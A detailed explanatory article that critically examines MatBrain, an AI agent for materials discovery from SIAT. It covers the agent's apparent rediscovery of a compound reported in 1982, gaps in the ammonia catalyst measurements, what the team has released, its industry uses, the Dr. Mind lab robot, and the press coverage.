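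MatBrain wrote the synthesis procedure, and the team followed it successfully. The main text doesn't give the temperatures or starting materials, so readers can't easily judge how much the procedure differed from earlier recipes for similar sulfides. In one earlier recipe, Sui and colleagues sealed iron, vanadium and sulfur in an evacuated tube with potassium iodide and held the tube at 800 °C for three days.

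X-ray diffraction of the product matched a crystal with the space group C2/m, chemical analysis gave the expected proportions of the three elements, and electron microscopy showed that the elements were evenly spread. The crystals were layered, so the team could split them into nanosheets, which expose more surface to the nitrogen.

These results show that the team made a crystalline cobalt vanadium sulfide with the right composition. They are weaker evidence about which metal atom sits where, because cobalt, with 27 electrons, and vanadium, with 23, scatter X-rays similarly. A structure from MatterGen puts one element in each position, whereas the real FeV₄S₈ was partly disordered, with iron filling 89% of one kind of position and 11% of another.

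### Chemists had made this compound by 1982

CoV₄S₈ came from a shortlist of compounds that MatBrain had not found in any existing database. But *Ternary vanadium sulfides* (Murugesan, Ramesh and colleagues, 1982) had described compounds with the formula MₓVS₂, where M is iron, cobalt or nickel and x is 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2. With cobalt and x = 1/4, the formula is Co₁/₄VS₂. Multiplying the subscripts by four gives CoV₄S₈.

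The reported structures also appear to match. Murugesan and colleagues found that the compounds with x = 1/4 have the same structure as V₅S₈. Sonego (2026) describes that structure as full layers of metal atoms alternating with partly filled ones. Replacing the vanadium in the partly filled layers with cobalt gives CoV₄S₈. The Materials Project lists V₅S₈ under C2/m, the space group that Shi and colleagues found for their product.

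Very different crystals can have the same space group, so a shared one doesn't prove that two compounds are the same. Sui and colleagues made KFe₂V₈S₁₆, which also has the space group C2/m but is built around tunnels. Comparing the cell dimensions and atomic positions would be more conclusive. Still, the two compounds have the same three elements in the same proportions, and the descriptions of their structures match closely. The likeliest explanation is that the Shenzhen team remade a known compound.

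The iron version has an even longer history. Kachi, Kosuge and Oka (1977), in *Magnetic properties of (FexV1−x)V2S4 and (FexV1−x)V4S8*, measured a series in which iron gradually replaces one of the five vanadium atoms in V₅S₈. The series leads towards FeV₄S₈, which is also in Murugesan and colleagues' family of compounds. Decades later, Sui and colleagues presented FeV₄S₈ as a new compound. Human chemists can also miss old work, particularly when the formula was written differently.

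A database search could easily have missed the cobalt compound, because crystal databases are built from detailed structures and Murugesan and colleagues worked those out only for two nickel compounds, NiV₂S₄ and NiV₄S₈. The Materials Project has an entry for NiV₄S₈. A candidate can therefore be missing from a database because nobody has made it, or because whoever made it never published the atomic positions.

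Mat-T1 can also search the scientific literature, which would have been the better check here. It would have needed to search for Co₁/₄VS₂ and "ternary vanadium sulfide" as well as CoV₄S₈, which a language model should be able to do. With only one compound about to go into the laboratory, it would also have been worth having a solid-state chemist spend an hour checking it.

The 1982 work makes the experiment weaker evidence that MatBrain can discover new compounds. It is still encouraging that the generator and the stability filter led to a compound that chemists can make. But a researcher could have reached the same formula by replacing the nickel in NiV₄S₈, a Materials Project entry, with cobalt, a standard way to find new candidates. Murugesan and colleagues studied the compound's structure, magnetism and electrical behaviour rather than catalysis, so using it to make ammonia may well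 be new.

### How other claims of novelty have failed

GNoME, an earlier AI system from Google DeepMind, had the same problem as MatBrain. In 2023, DeepMind reported that GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were stable according to calculations. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little that was at once new, believable and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that few laboratories could ever use. They mainly objected to calling the predictions materials before anyone had made them or shown what they were good for.

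A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, did make its compounds, and its developers reported in the same year that it had produced 41 new ones from 58 attempts in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which two metals are randomly distributed over the same positions in the crystal. The software had predicted versions in which each metal had its own positions, and these looked new because no database contained them.

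The most relevant case for MatBrain involves MatterGen itself. Its developers chose one generated structure, TaCr₂O₆, as their experimental test, and a different group at SIAT made it. Tantalum and chromium were mixed at random in the product. Juelsholt (2025) argues in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the product was a tantalum chromium oxide first reported in 1972, and that MatterGen's training data had included this oxide.

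In the A-Lab and MatterGen cases, software compared an ideally ordered crystal with records of disordered ones and found no match. The same may have happened with some of MatBrain's 38 candidates, because cobalt, iron, nickel and vanadium atoms are similar enough in size to trade places. The error with CoV₄S₈ seems simpler, since the evidence was in an old article. A careful check of the other 37 would need to compare each one with disordered structures and search for every way chemists might have written its formula.

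### Measuring the ammonia

To test the catalyst, the team placed the nanosheets on a square centimetre of carbon paper and put the paper in dilute hydrochloric acid. The test cell had two compartments separated by a membrane of Nafion, a plastic that lets positive ions through. The researchers bubbled nitrogen through the acid and applied a voltage for two hours. To measure how much ammonia had formed, they added chemicals that turn blue in its presence and measured how much light the solution absorbed.

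The preprint gives voltages relative to a hydrogen electrode in the same acid. At zero volts on this scale, making hydrogen is just possible in principle, and more negative values push electrons onto the catalyst harder. The ammonia yield is

yield = C V / (m t)

where C is the concentration of ammonia in the liquid, V is the liquid's volume, m is the mass of catalyst and t is the time. The highest yield was 34.6 micrograms of ammonia per hour per milligram of catalyst, at −0.55 volts. At that rate, a gram of catalyst would make about 0.8 grams of ammonia a day.

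The second measure, Faradaic efficiency, is the share of the electric charge that goes into the desired product:

FE = 3 F n / Q

Here n is the number of moles of ammonia, 3 is the number of electrons each molecule needs, F is the charge on a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs) and Q is the total charge. The highest efficiency was 4.3%, at −0.35 volts. Almost all of the remaining charge presumably went into making hydrogen. An efficiency of 4.3% is far too low for industry, but many catalysts for this reaction stay below 1%. The team detected no hydrazine, a possible by-product that also contains nitrogen.

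Shi and colleagues also ran the catalyst for five cycles with stable ammonia yields, and for 20 hours with a steady current. The five cycles are better evidence that ammonia production lasts, because the current in the 20-hour run mostly reflects hydrogen production.

The paper also cites, as an early sign of activity, that more current flowed when the liquid contained nitrogen rather than argon. At voltages where less than 5% of the current makes ammonia, that reaction alone should not produce a clearly visible difference. Nitrogen could also be changing how the catalyst makes hydrogen, or the extra current could come from small differences between two electrodes or in how well each gas had removed oxygen.

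### A tenfold discrepancy in the yield

The preprint gives two different masses for the catalyst on the carbon paper. In the electrode recipe, the researchers mixed 10 milligrams of nanosheets into about 1 millilitre of liquid and put 100 microlitres on the paper, which works out to about 1 milligram of catalyst. In the formula for the yield, the mass is given as 0.1 milligrams. This tenfold difference could have a simple explanation.

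| What happened | Catalyst on the paper | Ammonia in the liquid | True yield (µg per hour per mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe is misprinted | 0.1 mg | 0.23 µg per ml | 34.6 |
| The team divided by the wrong mass | 1 mg | 0.23 µg per ml | 3.5 |
| The mass in the formula is misprinted | 1 mg | 2.3 µg per ml | 34.6 |

The ammonia concentrations come from solving the yield formula for the concentration, C. With 0.1 milligrams of catalyst, two hours and 30 millilitres of liquid, C is 34.6 × 0.1 × 2 / 30, or 0.23 micrograms per millilitre.

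The discrepancy doesn't affect the Faradaic efficiency, since that formula doesn't include the mass of catalyst. The team measured the current and the efficiency at −0.55 volts, which together give the amount of ammonia and could settle the question. In the first two cases, the cell made about 7 micrograms in total. At an efficiency of no more than 4.3%, that requires an average current of at least 0.38 milliamps. The third case requires at least 3.8 milliamps.

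### Where else ammonia can come from

Seven micrograms is a very small amount of ammonia, and ammonia is found in air, in human breath and on laboratory equipment. Nitrogen oxides and other nitrogen compounds can also enter the cell, where the current turns them into ammonia much more easily than it does nitrogen gas.

The Nafion membrane is a particular concern because it absorbs ammonia and can release it in a later experiment. A square centimetre of Nafion 117, the type the team used, has about 33 micromoles of acidic sites that can hold ammonium ions. Seven micrograms of ammonia is 0.41 micromoles, so ammonium released from little more than 1% of those sites would account for the whole result.

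Impurities in the nitrogen supply could also have affected the result. The team used 99.999% pure nitrogen, which can contain up to 10 parts per million of other substances. The gas flowed at 30 millilitres a minute for half an hour before each test. If the flow continued through the two-hour test, about 4.5 litres passed through the liquid in total, containing up to 1.8 micromoles of impurities. Most of these would normally be harmless gases such as oxygen, argon and water vapour. But just over 2 parts per million of ammonia or nitrogen oxides would be enough to account for the measured 0.41 micromoles, if the cell captured and converted all of it. The main text doesn't mention purifying the gas.

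Shi and colleagues ran two controls, one with argon in place of nitrogen and one with the current off. Both gave negligible ammonia. They also report that background contamination was less than 3% of the yield. On the smaller estimate, this is less than 0.007 micrograms per millilitre, which is roughly at the limit of what this colour test can detect.

These controls rule out most of the common sources, but not all of them.

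| Source of ammonia | Argon, current on | Nitrogen, current off | Labelled nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, equipment or acid | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Membrane, released when current flows | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Nitrogen compounds in the catalyst, converted by the current | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Ammonia in the nitrogen supply | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
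| Nitrogen oxides in the nitrogen supply, converted by the current | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, if the labelled gas is clean |

The table applies only if contamination is the same in every run. If the membrane absorbs ammonia on one day and releases it on another, a control that shows no contamination doesn't rule it out in the test, so researchers need to repeat the controls several times.

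The last column describes the strongest test, which is to repeat the experiment with nitrogen gas made of the heavier isotope nitrogen-15. Nearly all natural nitrogen is nitrogen-14. If the catalyst converts the gas, the ammonia will contain nitrogen-15. Researchers can tell the two isotopes apart by nuclear magnetic resonance, because the hydrogen in ammonium gives a group of three peaks with nitrogen-14 and two with nitrogen-15. Yao, Zhao and Guo (2026) used this method for a related reaction that makes ammonia from nitrate, which is easier to convert than nitrogen gas. They used nitrate containing nitrogen-15 to verify where the ammonia came from.

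Andersen, Čolić and colleagues (2019) turned this into a full procedure in *A rigorous electrochemical ammonia synthesis protocol with quantitative isotope measurements*. Researchers first run the argon and no-current controls, then repeat the test with purified nitrogen-15 and check that it produces the same amount of ammonia as ordinary nitrogen. Purification is essential because bottles of nitrogen-15 can contain labelled ammonia and nitrogen oxides. The team used the procedure to test the most promising pure-metal catalysts in water and found that none made ammonia from nitrogen gas, but a lithium-based process in an organic solvent passed.

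The preprint's main text reports no test with nitrogen-15. Many earlier catalysts looked active until someone ran that test, so the ammonia from CoV₄S₈ is promising but still needs this confirmation, which would take a few days. If nitrogen-15 gave the same 0.23 micrograms per millilitre, impurities in the ordinary nitrogen could no longer explain the result.

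## Publication, release and use since September 2026

Shi and colleagues posted a preprint that included the catalyst work on 13 April 2026, and the journal article followed on 10 September. The team released a trial version of MatBrain the same day, and the public can download it from a SIAT website, according to Wu. On 26 November, the opening day of the China Hi-Tech Fair in Shenzhen, SIAT formally opened a Materials Artificial Intelligence Institute with Yu Xuefeng as its first director.

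An early version of MatBrain probably existed well before the preprint. By September 2025, the center's website listed an "AI cloud brain" among its technologies, and MatBrain's Chinese name ends in "cloud brain". Diao says the Chinese Academy of Sciences named related work one of its ten main advances in digital technology for 2025. But the two models in the preprint can't be older than April 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3, so anything the team achieved before then must have used other software.

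### The new institute

The institute existed before the November ceremony, which gave it a higher rank. In September, SIAT's home page listed it among the research units, alongside an institute for electronic materials. The list no longer included the broader materials institute to which Yu's center had belonged, so SIAT seems to have split that institute.

*中国科学院深圳先进技术研究院材料人工智能研究所揭牌* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina, gives the new institute's own figures. The institute has nearly 200 researchers from materials science, chemistry, physics, AI and other fields. Over the past five years, companies have signed research contracts with it worth more than 300 million yuan (a little over $40 million). It has also earned more than 50 million yuan from its patents and set up 10 joint projects with companies, each worth over 10 million yuan.

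These figures show that industry values the group's work, but they are weak evidence about MatBrain. The five-year period began in late 2021, long before Qwen3 existed, and the group also sells expertise in microcapsules, black phosphorus and other materials. The contract values may also exceed the money received so far, since companies often pay in stages.

In July, Shen (2026) had reported slightly lower totals for Yu's team, over 250 million yuan in contracts and eight joint projects, in the *Yangcheng Evening News* article *深圳造出了“机器人科学家”*. The difference suggests about 50 million yuan in new contracts within four months, but this is a rough estimate because both totals are rounded and cover slightly different periods.

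### What outsiders can inspect

Shi and colleagues say their code and source data are public in the GitHub repository MAIC-SIAT/matbrain. The table compares what they promise with what another laboratory would need.

| Part of MatBrain | What the preprint promises | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the control loop, Mat-MCP and training | Public | Rebuilding the system |
| Source data | Public | Checking the published results, if these are the numbers behind the figures |
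| Trained parameters of Mat-R1 and Mat-T1 | Nothing | Running the same two models |
| Training questions | Nothing explicit | Repeating the training |
| The 2,000 test questions | Nothing explicit | Testing newer models in the same way |

The preprint is the only evidence that the code and data are available, since none of the press reports mentions the repository. The preprint's main text doesn't name a licence. Without one, people can read the code but have no clear right to change or share it.

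The trained parameters are the most important missing item. With only the code, a laboratory would have to recreate the training questions and train both models again, and the resulting models would differ from the originals. The claimed 95% reduction in hardware cost also depends on a laboratory being able to run MatBrain on its own workstation, which it can't do without the parameters. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3 allows developers to publish modified versions, so it doesn't prevent the team from releasing the parameters.

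The team has a better reason to hold back some of the training data. It downloaded the articles through its library's subscriptions, and the ICSD is also a subscription database, so publishers might object to a public copy of text based on either. Test questions that use only the Materials Project are less of a problem, because it allows reuse with credit. Releasing those questions would let other researchers repeat the property tests with current models.

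The trial version may fill part of the gap. Wu gives a download address but doesn't say whether the software contains the two models or sends each question to a server at SIAT. The size of the download would be a good clue, because the models take up about 22 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. If the software depends on a server, people can try MatBrain but can't keep their data private or confirm that the system runs on two graphics cards.

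The team has also patented a lightweight research method that uses two cooperating models, and has registered the copyright in a related software platform. A patent can cover a method even when someone else writes the code from scratch, so a company building a similar pair of models would need to check the patent's claims. The repository's licence also matters here, because some open-source licences include permission to use the developer's patents and others don't.

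In the preprint, Shi and colleagues declare no competing interests. *Nature* journals ask authors to declare relevant patents and patent applications, so the published article may contain a fuller statement.

### Independent checks

No independent test of MatBrain is known, nor any citation or criticism in print by another research group. The journal article has been out for only three months, a short time for either, although the preprint has been public for almost eight. The journal's reviewers examined the article before publication, but reviewers rarely run a system themselves or repeat a laboratory experiment.

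Chemists could run a first check fairly easily with the trial version. They could ask it to predict 20 properties they have measured but not yet published, and ask a current general model with the same tools the same questions.

The press reports on MatBrain give no user or download numbers, so how many people use it is also unclear. MatChat 2.0, a rival system from another institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in nearby Dongguan, answers questions about materials from a collection of 800,000 papers and links each answer to its source. Yu Baozhu and Peng Qin (2026) report in *“AI+材料科学”全链条创新体系* that it has 18,000 registered users, a quarter of them from companies. That figure doesn't show how often they return.

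### Uses in industry

Yu told Diao that the team combines MatBrain with data from pilot production to build customised agents for companies. Pilot production is the stage between the laboratory and the factory, where engineers test whether a process still works in larger batches. Zhongke Advanced Materials, a company that grew out of the SIAT team, uses the technology on a pilot platform for functional materials. In 2025, the platform was among the first 21 that the Chinese government recognised at national level, and one of two for materials.

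The recognition is an achievement for the platform but weak evidence for MatBrain. It came in the same year Qwen3 was released, so the platform's record up to then must rest mostly on earlier work. Diao also doesn't describe a process that MatBrain changed or give before-and-after results.

The second use is at Xingfa Group, a large Chinese producer of phosphorus chemicals. The team combined MatBrain with the company's data to make a research system called "Xingfa Cloud Brain", which helps staff search and analyse the literature, design experiments and improve manufacturing processes. The team says the system helped Xingfa become one of the fastest-growing suppliers of raw materials for lithium iron phosphate batteries, a common type in electric cars.

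Xingfa's battery business is growing fast. CFi.cn's *兴发集团 Q2量价齐升 新材料驱动转型* (2026), an article on a Chinese investment site, reports that the company's new-energy materials brought in 3.03 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 and about 17% of its revenue. But the article attributes Xingfa's results to higher prices, larger sales and new capacity, and mentions a manufacturing agreement with the carmaker BYD but not AI.

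A research assistant could still have contributed, for example by helping engineers fix a production problem sooner. The company could show this by publishing the yield, energy use or number of failed batches for one process before and after it introduced the system. Revenue depends on too many other things to be a useful measure.

Shen describes a similar success, in which the team's "intelligent system" optimised lithium iron phosphate production and helped a partner build a line that can make 300,000 tonnes. The partner's business grew by 541% in a year. Shen doesn't name the partner, and it is unclear whether it was Xingfa. CFi.cn lists a 300,000-tonne project at Xingfa, but that plant is for iron phosphate, an ingredient of lithium iron phosphate, and had not started production as of August.

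### Dr. Mind

Dr. Mind is a two-armed laboratory robot that Yu's team built and that MatBrain is meant to direct. Shen watched it carry out a complete centrifuge run, spinning samples at high speed to separate their contents. Without help, the robot opened the lid, picked up the test tubes, arranged them to balance their weight, closed the lid and reset the machine. The tubes must be balanced because an uneven load can damage a centrifuge.

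The team reports that the robot, after practising in a simulation, successfully loads the centrifuge 92% of the time. That is impressive for a robot with hands, but not yet good enough for long unattended experiments. If failures are independent, ten attempts in a row will all succeed only about 43% of the time. A person would still have to be nearby, or the robot would have to recognise its failures and recover from them.

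The public accounts differ on how closely MatBrain and the robot are connected.

| Capability | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Running a centrifuge unaided | A reporter watched it |
| Repeating movements to within 0.5%, drawing glowing fibres, tending crystals for days | The team's account |
| Carrying out a decision by MatBrain | A press photograph of a demonstration, with no details of the task |
| Repeatedly planning experiments, running them and learning from the results | Complete in the July reports, but still a goal in the later ones |

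In July, the *Yangcheng Evening News*'s English version of the story, *Shenzhen's AI robot scientist speeds up key materials research* (2026), described "a fully autonomous research loop". But three months earlier, the preprint had mentioned connecting MatBrain to robots only as a hope. In September, Diao wrote that the team was still working to make MatBrain the robot's decision-maker. The November article on Sina also says the institute will further explore a closed loop from design to experiment.

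The later descriptions are more credible because they are more cautious and come from the same team. The July reports may also refer to a different agent, since they describe the robot's "brain" as a dual-mode system without naming MatBrain. MARS had already run a closed loop for perovskite nanocrystals, so doing the same with MatBrain and Dr. Mind seems achievable. The clearest evidence would be a complete record of one project, including every time a person intervened.

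The team says it also used its robotic system to develop magnetic microspheres with a Shenzhen biotechnology company. Laboratories use these tiny beads to separate biological molecules. Shen reports that the system made experiments dozens of times more efficient than manual work and that the beads perform as well as imported ones. The efficiency gain is plausible for testing many recipes, since a machine can work day and night, but the article doesn't give the number of experiments or how long the manual work took.

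The next plans include preparing cells in cleanrooms and running other experiments that are unsuitable for people. Yu told Shen that robots are good at repetitive, lengthy or dangerous work but can't replace the human ability to propose original ideas. Yu's view is more modest than that of the September press reports, which credit MatBrain with forming the hypothesis behind the catalyst search.

### Was MatBrain the first?

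Diao and Wu call MatBrain the first lightweight agent in materials research with two cooperating models. In its headline, SIAT omits "lightweight" and calls MatBrain the first "dual-model" agent for creating materials. Neither claim appears in the preprint's main text or in Xinhua's English report of 12 September.

Other materials agents divided their work before MatBrain, including MARS, VASPilot and ChatMat, which had all done so by early 2026. *Modular Large Language Model Agents for Multi-Task Computational Materials Science* (2025) describes another, MatSciAgent, in which a master agent identifies the type of task and passes it to a specialist agent with the right programs. By January 2026, there were enough of these systems for a review, *多智能体在物理材料计算领域的应用* by Wu Ying, Lu Zhongyi and Gao Zefeng (2026), which focuses on how the systems assign roles and connect tools.

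Like MatBrain, MatPilot, developed by China's National University of Defense Technology, separates thinking from doing. Ye Yicong describes it in *认知与执行双轮驱动* as combining a part for reasoning and decisions with a part for carrying out experiments. MatPilot also pairs large models with small ones.

The claim to be first is more plausible when read narrowly. VASPilot, ChatMat and MARS all relied on prompted general models, whereas MatBrain has a separately trained small model for each role. MatBrain may therefore be the first of this specific kind, but the claim depends heavily on the words "lightweight" and "two-model", and nobody appears to have checked it systematically.

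### How the press covered it

The September coverage relied almost entirely on the team. Diao, Wu and Xinhua all repeat the 66% and 95% figures and use nearly the same quotation from Shi Tongyu about why one small model can't do both jobs well. None of them quotes a scientist from outside SIAT.

The only outside opinion comes from the journal's editor. Diao and Wu report in identical words that the editor praised the article as very valuable work in AI for materials. Neither names the editor or links to the comment, so it probably reached them through the team. The editor was also likely to think well of an article they had just accepted.

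On 12 September, the *Yangcheng Evening News* posted a video titled *让AI能“想”会“做”，深圳团队造出机器人科学家最强大脑* (2026), which calls MatBrain the "strongest brain" for a robot scientist. Its caption repeats the claim that MatBrain was first and credits another newspaper, the *Shenzhen Evening News*. Just over two hours later, the same text appeared on Sina again, credited to the broadcaster JSTV. These posts repeat one account, so they don't independently confirm it.

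Coverage of MatBrain also became less accurate as it spread. In October, Xinhua's video *What if your lab partner is a robot?* (2026) presented MatBrain as a robot colleague. MatBrain is software, and people did the laboratory work in the catalyst study.
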